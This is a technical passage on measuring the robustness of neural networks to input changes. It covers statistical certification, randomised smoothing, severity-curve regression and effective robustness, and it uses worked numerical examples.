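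At 40 random moves per step, the test takes at most about 2,600 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need 46 billion trials without a failure to support the same claim at the same 1 per cent risk. With two samples, however, an estimate of a probability of one in ten billion would usually be wrong by a factor of more than 100. The 1 per cent risk is exact only if the random moves produce fresh samples, which a finite number of moves achieves only approximately.

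The most informative experiment tested five properties on each of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Tit and colleagues set the critical probability at 10⁻⁵⁰ and compared their verdicts with those of a formal tool.

| Verdict of the formal tool | Certified by the test | Not certified by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Property holds | 107 | 0 |
| Property does not hold | 9 | 103 |
| No verdict | 2 | 4 |

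Tit and colleagues attribute the nine wrong certificates to a critical probability that was too high, which would mean that the failures occupy less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the permitted region. These networks have five inputs, so a compact region of that size would span about a ten-billionth of the range of each input. That is possible, but the samples may instead have become stuck where small steps did not lead to the failures. Ten repetitions gave identical verdicts, which fits either explanation.

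On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the test certified 85 per cent of the images at a critical probability of 10⁻³⁵, while an incomplete formal method, which can reject safe images, proved 22 per cent safe. The test's certificates concern uniform random noise, so it can accept images on which a deliberate attack would succeed. On 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the test certified 81 per cent when changes were limited to 0.02 and 59 per cent at 0.06, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and took about half a minute per photograph.

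Both splitting methods use only the network's outputs. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, also use its gradients, which indicate how each input value affects the output.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to obtain a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. It builds a new classifier out of an existing one. The new classifier's answer is the class that the old one would choose most often if one added Gaussian noise to the input again and again. A small shift of the input changes those vote shares only a little, so a class with a large majority keeps it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns this into a procedure:

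1. Classify a few noisy copies of the input and guess the winning class from their votes.
2. Classify a fresh, larger set of noisy copies and count the votes for that class. Counting the first votes again would favour a class that had won by luck.
3. Calculate a lower bound p on the class's true vote share, at a confidence of, say, 99.9 per cent. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes this as a Clopper-Pearson bound.
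4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, certify the answer for all changes shorter than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous votes, p is 0.9931 and R is 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous votes, R is 1.91, so a hundred times as many votes extends the guarantee by only about half.

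The stated confidence accounts only for chance variation in the votes. Unlike a certificate from Tit and colleagues, the guarantee does not assume that real changes are random. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so up to ten wrong certificates among 10,000 pictures certified at 99.9 per cent confidence would be unsurprising. Apart from such errors, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least r is a lower bound on its adversarial accuracy at that limit.

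The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, which needs special training to cope with the noise. Every answer requires many runs, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time this adds to prediction and certification the method's main weakness. The radius also limits the total length of the change, while RobustBench's main table limits the change to each pixel value separately. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the permitted 8/255 gives a total length of 1.74, so a certificate with a radius of 1.23 does not cover every change RobustBench permits.

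## Modelling error as the change grows stronger

An average over severities does not show how a network's accuracy changes as the severity increases. Suppose network A scores 90, 85, 75, 60 and 40 per cent at severities 1 to 5 of artificial fog, while network B scores 74, 72, 70, 68 and 66. Both average 70 per cent, but A is the better choice for light fog and B for thick fog. The average also depends on which severities the evaluator includes. Over severities 1 to 3, A averages 83 per cent and B 72, while over severities 3 to 5, A averages 58 and B 68. The mean corruption error (mCE) has the same weakness because it adds up the errors at all severities.

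### Fitting a curve to right and wrong answers

Logistic regression describes how the probability of a right answer changes with severity. The data have one row for each image at each severity, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. If p is the probability of a right answer, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × severity.

A program finds the a and b that make the observed answers most probable. Because the straight line is in log-odds, the predicted accuracy always stays between 0 and 100 per cent. With an intercept a of 2.2 and a slope b of −0.6, the predictions are:

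| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 83% | 73% | 60% | 45% | 31% |

The intercept is the fitted log-odds of a right answer on clean inputs. If the accuracy it implies differs from the measured clean accuracy, the straight line fits badly at severity 0. With a slope of −0.6, each extra severity level multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^−0.6, or 0.55. The drop in accuracy varies, from 7 percentage points between severities 0 and 1 to 15 between 3 and 4. Accuracy reaches 50 per cent where the log-odds are zero, at a severity of −a/b = 2.2/0.6, or about 3.7.

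The half-accuracy point is easy to explain, but some researchers define it differently. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) defines it as the severity at which a network keeps half of its *clean* accuracy. In this example, half of the clean accuracy is 45 per cent, which the network reaches at severity 4.0.

An ordinary logistic curve eventually falls to zero, but a network that guesses between two equally common classes still gets half the answers right. *Learning to Observe* (2019) gives a formula from research on human perception that allows for this: γ + (1 − γ) × f(severity), where γ is the share right by guessing and f is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the curve's midpoint is at 75 per cent. Accuracy can still fall below the guessing rate. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), models that answered yes-or-no questions about images switched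 from "Yes" to "No" as noise increased, and their accuracy fell towards 0. That can happen only if "Yes" is nearly always the right answer, so the lowest accuracy depends on the mix of labels as well as the number of options.

### Allowing for the difficulty of each example

The same image appears at every severity, so its results are not independent. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each image i its own adjustment uᵢ:

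log-odds = a + uᵢ + b × severity.

The model assumes that these adjustments, called random intercepts, follow a bell curve around zero, and it estimates their standard deviation. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of whether models that process images and text give in to pressure from the user, estimated a standard deviation of 1.66. With that spread, a network that gets a typical image right 90 per cent of the time (log-odds of 2.2) would get an image one standard deviation harder right 63 per cent of the time, and an image one standard deviation easier right 98 per cent of the time.

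The slope in a mixed-effects model describes a single image, not average accuracy. If the standard deviation across images is 1.66 and each image has a slope of −0.6, the slope for average accuracy is only about −0.43, because different images fail at different severities. Slopes from ordinary and mixed-effects models are therefore not comparable. The half-accuracy point is 3.7 in both cases, because harder and easier images balance out there.

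Kutomanov (2026) uses this property in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*. He gave seven language models texts to copy, along with rules for replacing certain words, and increased the load by lengthening the texts and adding rules. Because the spread of difficulty between requests changed with the load, his choice of spread affected the load at which a model got 95 per cent right, but not the load at which it got 50 per cent right. At the 50 per cent level, the models could handle between 10 and 36 rules.

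A model with only a random intercept for each image still assumes that severity affects every image equally. But blur may make a small bird unrecognisable while leaving a bus recognisable. Giving each image its own slope as well allows for such differences. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on the automatic marking of short answers, found that models with random intercepts alone could give overly optimistic or unstable conclusions. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses mixed-effects models to include variation between training runs.

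### Testing whether one model degrades faster

To compare two networks, the evaluator puts their results in one regression and adds an interaction between network and severity. If M is 0 for network A and 1 for network B, the model is

log-odds = a + uᵢ + d × M + b × severity + c × M × severity.

The coefficient c is the difference between the two slopes. If A's slope is −0.6 and B's is −0.4, c is 0.2. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the difference could be due to chance. The evaluator fits the model with and without the interaction and compares how probable each version makes the data. *Talked Out of the Truth* used this test to check whether the effect of different kinds of pressure depended on how the conversation was divided into turns. It found a χ² of 53.5 for four extra coefficients (p < 10⁻⁹), so the study compared the kinds of pressure separately for each turn setting.

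The result of an interaction test can depend on the scale. In an earlier example, one model fell from 95 to 90 per cent and another from 60 to 54. If these are the accuracies at severities 0 and 1, the more accurate model has the steeper slope in log-odds (−0.75 against −0.25), but it loses fewer percentage points (5 against 6). With enough data, both differences would be statistically significant but in opposite directions. The evaluator should therefore choose the scale beforehand.

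The scales always agree on which of two models lost more if the models start level or their curves cross. A model that starts ahead and finishes behind has lost more on any scale that keeps accuracies in order. Kutomanov cites a programming test in which GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 started almost level, solving 49.0 and 48.0 per cent of the tasks. When they had to switch between unfinished tasks, they solved 43.0 and 34.5 per cent, so Kimi K3 lost more on both scales. Readers can check whether models start level or cross if a report shows each model's fitted accuracy at each severity. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports averages of this kind for search systems, after allowing for the difficulty of each query and data set.

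### Networks that predict quantities

For a network that predicts quantities, the evaluator can regress the absolute error on severity. For example, an intercept of 2 gigawatts and a slope of 0.5 gigawatts per severity level mean that the average error grows from 2 gigawatts on clean inputs to 4.5 at severity 5.

Regressing the logarithm of the squared error instead assumes that each severity level multiplies the error by the same factor. A slope of 0.4 multiplies the squared error by e^0.4 = 1.49 and the typical error by 1.22 per level, so an error of 2 gigawatts at severity 0 becomes 5.4 at severity 5. The log scale can also reverse which of two increases is larger. An increase from 4 to 6 gigawatts is larger in absolute terms than one from 1 to 2, but smaller as a ratio.

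The logarithm gives little weight to rare large errors. In an earlier example, moving one prediction in 100 by 50 units raised the root mean square error by 41 per cent. The average log squared error would imply an increase of only about 3 per cent. The logarithm also exaggerates differences between tiny errors and is undefined for an error of zero. If large errors matter most, the evaluator should compare the root mean square error at each severity directly.

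### How severity curves mislead

Severity levels are labels, and the steps between them need not be equal. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a weak blur that imitates frosted glass lowered nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while strong darkening lowered them by 1.6. The blur did less damage at higher severities, so a straight line would slope the wrong way. The benchmark counts any such reversal as real, even one of a single question, because the random seeds are fixed. But fixed seeds don't remove the sampling error from using only 869 questions. The result for the blur is more convincing because it is an average over nine models and appears in both question sets.

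One remedy is to estimate a separate coefficient for each severity level and see whether the fit improves. Another is to replace the level with a physical quantity, such as the width of the blur. Levels still aren't comparable across corruptions, so each corruption needs its own slope.

A smooth curve can also miss a sudden collapse. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested networks that find camouflaged animals, and two of them, PFNet and ZoomNet, did much worse under blur at severity 4 than at severity 3. Plotting the measured scores next to the fitted curve shows such a drop. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) gives a numerical check for abrupt changes inside networks, and it also works for accuracy. The check takes the change from each level to the next, then the differences between those changes. For network A at the start of this section, the changes are −5, −10, −15 and −20, so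 the differences are all −5 and the decline speeds up steadily. For accuracies of 88, 87, 86, 50 and 48, the differences are 0, −35 and 34, and their wide spread shows the collapse.

The data don't support predictions beyond the tested severities. A logistic curve fitted to network B's scores doesn't reach 50 per cent until about severity 12, on a scale that ends at 5. The report should state only that B stayed above 50 per cent at every severity tested.

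### CNS-Bench

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to vary the strength of changes such as snow or a painted style. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, they trained a "slider", a small adjustment to the generator's internal numbers. Multiplying the adjustment by a scale s makes the change weaker or stronger. They applied the slider only in the last 75 per cent of the generation steps so that the object would keep its shape.

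They generated 420,000 images at scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. An automatic filter removed those that no longer seemed to show the right class and left 192,168, with equal numbers at each scale. In a check of 300 of these, people judged three to show the wrong class. Dünkel and colleagues then tested more than 40 classifiers. Two of them have the same average accuracy, 86 per cent, but very different curves:

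| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (%) | 91 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 82 | 75 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

The filter may have helped CLIP here, because it used CLIP's own measure of similarity to decide which images to remove.

The failure point of an image is the smallest scale at which the classifier misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, while most failures under the cartoon style occurred around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start answering "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. The network ConvNeXt also failed abruptly around 1.5 under the painted style, whereas DeiT-3 declined gradually.

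Averaging the failure points can be misleading because the average leaves out images that never fail. Suppose one classifier fails on 10 of 100 images, all at scale 1. Another fails on the same 10 at scale 1 and on 40 more at scale 2.5. The average failure points are 1.0 and 2.2, so the classifier with five times as many failures looks more robust. Reporting the share of images that have failed by each scale avoids this problem.

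The scale is continuous, but equal increases do not have equal effects. Raising the scale by 0.5 strengthened the change in only 73 per cent of cases, according to an automatic measure. People could clearly identify the change in 24 per cent of images at scale 1, 49 per cent at 1.5, 76 per cent at 2 and 84 per cent at 2.5.

Larger networks generally did better on the changed images, and Dünkel and colleagues conclude that higher clean accuracy explains this, not size itself. In the DeiT-3 family, the correlation between size and accuracy on changed images was −0.36 after they removed the influence of clean accuracy. However, their own figures leave room for doubt:

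| DeiT-3 network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet photographs (%) | Generated images, scale 0 (%) | Generated images, scale 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 | 81.3 | 92 | 77 |
| Medium | 39 | 82.9 | 92 | 78 |
| Base | 87 | 83.7 | 91 | 79 |
| Large | 304 | 84.6 | 91 | 80 |
| Huge | 632 | 85.1 | 92 | 81 |

On ImageNet photographs, each larger network is also more accurate, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and clean accuracy with only five networks. On the unchanged generated images, the networks are almost equally accurate, yet the larger ones do better at scale 2.5. Clean accuracy on the generated images therefore doesn't explain the larger networks' advantage.

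### Several changes at once

Real inputs often change in several ways together, for example when a camera moves in fog. Three changes, each at severities 0 to 5, give 216 combinations: one clean test, 15 with a single change, 75 with two and 125 with three. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) try to predict the results for the 125 three-change combinations from the results for the other 91.

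If the changes act independently, they propose multiplying the accuracies, so 90 per cent under one change and 80 per cent under another give a predicted 72 per cent under both. This counts errors on clean inputs twice. Their object detector for driving scenes has a clean accuracy of 82.2 per cent, so two harmless changes would give a prediction of 67.6 per cent. Their χ² test, which compares such predictions with measured results, could then indicate an interaction that doesn't exist. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy corrects this.

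Even after that correction, what counts as "no interaction" depends on the scale used. Suppose accuracy is 90 per cent on clean images, 80 with blur and 70 with noise. If blur and noise do not interact, the predicted accuracy with both is 60 per cent when the losses are added in percentage points, 62 when the shares of accuracy that remain are multiplied, and 51 when the losses are added in log-odds.

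Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on results from both single changes and pairs of changes. Its success therefore doesn't show that single-change results are enough, and they argue that testing changes separately cannot reveal how they interact.

Arif and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and pairs of questions. More than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. But this count includes the 91 results used for training, so up to 17 per cent of the combinations of three changes could have had larger errors. They reported an error below 7 per cent for groups of tests, but it reached 10.9 points in one task when all three changes had a severity of 3 or more.

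A random forest cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest it saw in training. Three strong changes can do more damage than any two, and the forest will then be too optimistic. (The paper describes positive errors as pessimistic, but it defines error as predicted minus actual accuracy, so they are optimistic.)

The method needs 58 per cent fewer network runs than testing every combination, and stopping tests early raised the reduction to between 62 and 83 per cent on four tasks. Testing single changes and pairs first also gave better predictions than testing the same number of randomly chosen combinations. Arif and colleagues recommend adding some tests with three changes if an evaluator suspects interactions that pairs don't reveal. People should also check the inputs with three changes, because combined changes can make an image unrecognisable even when each one is mild.

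## Comparing models that differ in clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why accuracy on changed inputs is a poor measure of robustness. The changed inputs lower one model's accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent and another's from 90 to 76. The second model scores one point higher on the changed inputs, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

Clean accuracy confounds the comparison because it differs between the models and also affects their scores on changed inputs. A network that recognises more objects in ordinary photographs will usually recognise more in unusual ones too. If a new training method raises accuracy on noisy images from 50 to 55 per cent, the network may have become more robust to noise, or it may just have become better at recognising objects in general. To tell which, one needs to know how a network trained without the new method,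 but with the same clean accuracy, would score on the noisy images.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is accuracy on changed inputs minus the accuracy that a fitted trend predicts from clean accuracy. Calculating it takes five steps:

1. Choose reference models that cover a wide range of clean accuracy and had no special training for robustness. Score them on both test sets.
2. Convert all the accuracies to log-odds or to probits. The probit of an accuracy is the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.
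3. Fit a straight line that predicts the converted changed score from the converted clean score.
4. Use the line to predict the changed score of the model under study, and convert the prediction back to an accuracy.
5. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual one.

Suppose the line in log-odds has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% |
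| Clean log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Predicted changed log-odds | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Predicted changed accuracy | 67.9% | 81.4% |
| Actual changed accuracy | 72% | 80% |
| Effective robustness (points) | +4.1 | −1.4 |

The drops of 8 and 10 points are similar in size, but ordinary models with A's clean accuracy lose 12.1 points here and those with B's lose 8.6. A 10-point drop would therefore be better than usual for A but worse than usual for B. Measured against the same line, the two models in Taori and colleagues' example would have an effective robustness of +7.1 and −5.4. A model with a value of zero still loses as much accuracy as the reference models do.

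The same subtraction helps when comparing two changed test sets, as in the earlier comparison of corruptions with natural shifts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, removes the part of each score that is predictable from performance on ordinary test data, then correlates what is left.

### Relative robustness

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose an ordinary network lies on the line above, with an accuracy of 85 per cent on clean inputs and 74.3 per cent on changed inputs. Special training turns it into model A, whose accuracies are 80 and 72 per cent. Its effective robustness has risen from 0 to 4.1 points, but it now makes more mistakes on both kinds of input.

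Relative robustness is a model's accuracy on changed inputs after an intervention minus the same model's accuracy on those inputs without it. Here it is 72 − 74.3 = −2.3 points, so the intervention lowered accuracy on changed inputs. Relative robustness also equals the change in effective robustness plus the change in predicted accuracy, which here is 4.1 − 6.4 = −2.3 points.

Relative robustness is not enough by itself either. If better training had moved the network along the line from 85 to 90 per cent clean accuracy, its accuracy on changed inputs would have risen by 7.1 points. Users would benefit, but the network would be no more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore want a useful intervention to have both positive relative robustness and positive effective robustness.

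Effective robustness and accuracy on changed images can move in opposite directions while a network learns. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took networks already trained on a large image collection and trained them further on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then fell, while accuracy on both clean and changed images kept rising. By the end of training, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet. A network stopped at the peak would have made more mistakes on the changed images than the finished one.

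### The 2020 testbed

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, and fitted their trends only to the 78 standard models, whose developers had used the usual ImageNet training set and had not aimed for robustness. Another 86 models had some robustness intervention, and 30 had much more training data. (These three groups add up to only 194.)

The standard models' clean accuracy was a good predictor of their accuracy on four natural test sets. The r-squared of the fit was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for single frames from YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues think the YTBB-Robust fit is worse mainly because the classes in those videos match ImageNet's poorly.

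Most robustness interventions had little effect on these test sets. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the trend on ImageNetV2 were trained on extra data, and their advantage was small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images had +1.5. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million extra images, had +1.1, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had −0.2.

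Training on more of the same data did not improve effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, which lowered their accuracy but did not change their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Reducing the number of classes had the same result.

Results for adversarially trained models show why both measures are needed. For neighbouring frames in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the effective robustness of +6.7 points given earlier covered all such models, while the relative robustness of −8.5 points covered only the ResNet-50 models. The ResNet-50 models alone had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points. If the plain ResNet-50 lay on the trend, their lower accuracy on the clean frames must have reduced their predicted score by almost 13 points. On YTBB-Robust, the same models averaged +3.9 points for effective robustness and −0.7 for relative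 robustness.

One adversarially trained model did well on both measures for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Its effective robustness was +22.7 points and its relative robustness was +5.7 points. Some models trained on extra data had even higher effective robustness, up to +29.1 points, but their data may have included renditions.

### How widely the line holds

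That testbed contained only ImageNet classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models on a wider range of tasks and fitted lines to the probits of the accuracies.

| Training data | Changed test set | Models | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
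| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Older methods, such as nearest neighbours, lay on the same line as neural networks. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line. Some input changes, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, produced no clear line, and the next section covers these exceptions.

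Models can differ meaningfully in their distance from the line even when R-squared is high, because R-squared depends on how widely their accuracies vary. If accuracy on changed inputs has a standard deviation of 15 points across the models, an R-squared of 0.99 means that models typically fall about 1.5 points from the line. That distance is small compared with the whole range, but it could decide the choice between two good models.

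### Why the accuracies fall on a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive an approximately linear trend from two conditions. The first is that a weaker model is rarely right on images that a stronger one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, the weaker model in every pair was right where the stronger one was wrong on fewer than 9 per cent of images, and in about three quarters of the pairs on fewer than 5 per cent.

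For example, suppose three models have clean accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and each is right wherever a weaker one is. All three are then right on 60 per cent of images, only the better two on another 10 per cent, and only the best on another 10 per cent. The changed set contains these groups in different proportions. If both 10 per cent groups shrink to 8 per cent, the three models still lie exactly on a line. If one shrinks to 8 per cent and the other grows to 12, the middle model is 2 points away from the line through the other two. If they become 40 and 0 per cent, it is 20 points away.

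The second condition is therefore that such groups do not grow or shrink too much. Mania and Sra found that between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, groups shrank by up to about 31 per cent and grew by up to about 38 per cent, plus a small allowance for the rarest groups. Changes within those limits would be enough to move models off the line if the models made their mistakes independently. Three such models with clean accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent could score 65, 57 and 83 per cent on the changed set.

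For similar models, the theory guarantees only a rough line. Given the measured limits, and if a weaker model beats a stronger one on at most 5 per cent of images, it guarantees that the three models are within 4.2 points of some line. In the data, every model was within 1 point of the line fitted to probits. The theory also does not explain why the models are so similar.

It does suggest that models far from the line should make predictions unlike those of standard models, and Andreassen and colleagues found this in their networks. At their peak of effective robustness, the networks correctly classified about 10 per cent of the images that every model in the comparison group had got wrong.

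Miller and colleagues offer another explanation, which also gives a reason for using probits. In their simplified model, each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, this random movement barely affects a linear classifier trained without knowledge of it. The shift therefore multiplies the probit of each such classifier's accuracy by about α/γ. If α/γ is 0.7, a clean accuracy of 90 per cent falls to 81.5 per cent, and 80 per cent falls to 72.2 per cent. Extra training data could contain information about the direction of the shift, and a model that learned from them could end up above the line.

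### Reference models and the scale of the fit

The choice of reference models determines what effective robustness measures. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits its line only to models trained from scratch because it tests what pretraining adds. Including pretrained models in the fit could raise the line and make the benefit look smaller. In the wildlife task, pretrained models follow a separate line, so a network could be far from the line for models trained from scratch and still be typical of pretrained models.

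The scale matters most outside the range of the reference models. Suppose the line passes through two reference models, one whose accuracy falls from 60 per cent on the clean set to 45 per cent on the changed set, and another whose accuracy falls from 75 to 62 per cent. A new model scores 95 per cent on the clean set and 88 per cent on the changed set.

| Scale of the fit | Prediction at 68% clean | Prediction at 95% clean | Effective robustness of the new model |
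|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 54.1% | 84.7% | +3.3 |
| Probit | 53.7% | 90.3% | −2.3 |
| Log-odds | 53.6% | 91.1% | −3.1 |

Within the reference models' range of clean accuracy, the three predictions differ by half a point. But at 95 per cent, whether the new model looks robust or fragile depends on the choice of scale. A team whose model is more accurate than every reference model should find more accurate reference models or leave effective robustness out of the report.

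R-squared is a weak guide to the right scale. For the 66 ImageNet classifiers, Mania and Sra report an R-squared of 0.988 with plain accuracy and 0.998 with probits. Both are high, but the largest distance from the line was 4.4 points with plain accuracy and 1.0 with probits. A model could therefore appear to have several points of effective robustness only because the line was fitted on the wrong scale. Two joined straight segments fitted the plain accuracies almost as well as the probit line did, with an R-squared of 0.997. If the fit is bad, a plot of the distances from the line against clean accuracy shows a curve instead of a random scatter.

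Clean performance also confounds comparisons of networks that predict quantities. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, divides a reference model's error by the tested model's error on each changed set. A network with half the reference model's error on both clean and changed data would score 2, even though the change increases both models' errors by the same proportion. The benchmark reports a separate stability score, which compares each model with a counterpart trained without the shift. An evaluator with enough reference models could instead fit a line to the logarithms of their clean and changed errors. If ordinary models' errors grow by half, a network whose error rises from 2.0 to 2.6 has an error 13 per cent below the expected 3.0.

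### Noise and related models

Effective robustness contains the sampling error of two scores. If model A's results come from 1,000 clean images and 1,000 unrelated changed ones, the standard errors are 1.26 and 1.42 points. Near 80 per cent, a change of 1 point in clean accuracy moves the prediction by about 1.23 points, so the standard error of effective robustness is

√(1.42² + (1.23 × 1.26)²) = 2.1 points.

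The 95 per cent interval around +4.1 then runs from about 0 to 8.2, even if the line is exact. A clean score that is low by chance makes a model look more robust than it is. If A had scored 78 per cent on the clean images instead of 80, its effective robustness would have been +6.5.

Researchers usually test the reference models on the same images as the model being evaluated, so an unusually hard sample of changed images lowers the fitted line as well as that model's score. A bootstrap can account for this if, in each round, it resamples the images, recalculates every model's accuracy and refits the line.

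Noise in the clean scores also makes the fitted line too flat, because ordinary regression treats those scores as exact. The slope shrinks by the factor

true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

Sampling noise in measured clean accuracy flattens the fitted slope. The effect is negligible for models that range from 57 to over 80 per cent on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. But suppose the models' true clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points around 80 per cent, and each model is tested on its own sample of 500 images. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the slope shrinks to about 56 per cent of its true value. As a result, models with high clean accuracy will tend to look more robust than they are, and those with low clean accuracy less robust. Testing all models on the same images and choosing reference models with a wider range of accuracies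 both reduce the problem.

Ordinary models do not lie exactly on the line, so a small positive effective robustness means little. In Taori and colleagues' results for ImageNetV2, the standard models GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 had effective robustness of +1.0 and −0.8 points. A second ResNet-50 with nearly identical clean accuracy to the first had −0.4. The +1.1 points of EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) are therefore hardly remarkable.

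The shaded band often drawn around a fitted line shows the uncertainty of the line, not the range in which ordinary models fall, so it can hide how widely those models scatter. If 78 independent models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the line, the line's height in the middle is uncertain by only about 0.1 points either way, but a new ordinary model could easily be 1 point away from it.

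Even that band is too narrow if many reference models are related. Taori and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling models as if they were independent, but their standard models include several sizes of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. By the design-effect formula, if 78 models formed 13 families of six and the distances from the line had a correlation of 0.5 within families, the estimate of the line's height would be only about as precise as one from 22 independent models. The 1,060 CIFAR-10 models in the table above likewise amount to fewer than 1,060 independent confirmations. Resampling whole families gives a more realistic band. It is also useful to leave out one family at a time and check how well the remaining models predict it.

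### Models trained on different data

The largest apparent exception to the trend is CLIP, a 2021 image model from OpenAI. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes, so it can be tested on ImageNet without being trained on it. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on natural shifts by up to 75 per cent.

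Later work traced the advantage to the kind of images in CLIP's training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out training set size as the cause, because size alone had not affected effective robustness in earlier experiments. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) argues that effective robustness is useful for comparing sources of training data because it removes the influence of the number of examples. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on either the natural photographs or the renditions in LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. On sketches and renditions, the model trained on natural photographs had effective robustness much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet models.

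A comparison between models with different training data depends on which test set counts as clean. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models appeared more robust when the clean test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was drawn from YFCC.

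Suppose model P is trained on collection 1 and gets 80 per cent on test images from that collection but 70 per cent on images from collection 2. Model Q is trained on collection 2 and gets 70 per cent on collection 1 and 80 per cent on collection 2. Both get 68 per cent on the changed set. If the clean set comes from collection 1, the line from the worked example predicts 67.9 per cent for P and 56.5 per cent for Q, so Q appears to have an advantage of more than 11 points. If the clean set comes from collection 2, P appears to have the same advantage. Each model looks robust when the clean set does not match its training data, because its low clean score leads to a low prediction.

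Shi and colleagues therefore predict changed accuracy from two clean test sets at once, one for each source of training data:

changed log-odds = w₁ × first clean log-odds + w₂ × second clean log-odds + b.

This is a plane instead of a line. P and Q would get the same prediction if both test sets had equal weight. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on parts of each collection and on mixtures of the two. For LAION, they made a test set of 20,400 images by matching captions with ImageNet class names. Adding the second clean test set raised the R-squared on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982 for ImageNet and LAION models.

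The table gives effective robustness in points, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

| Models | One clean set (ImageNet) | Two clean sets |
|---|---|---|
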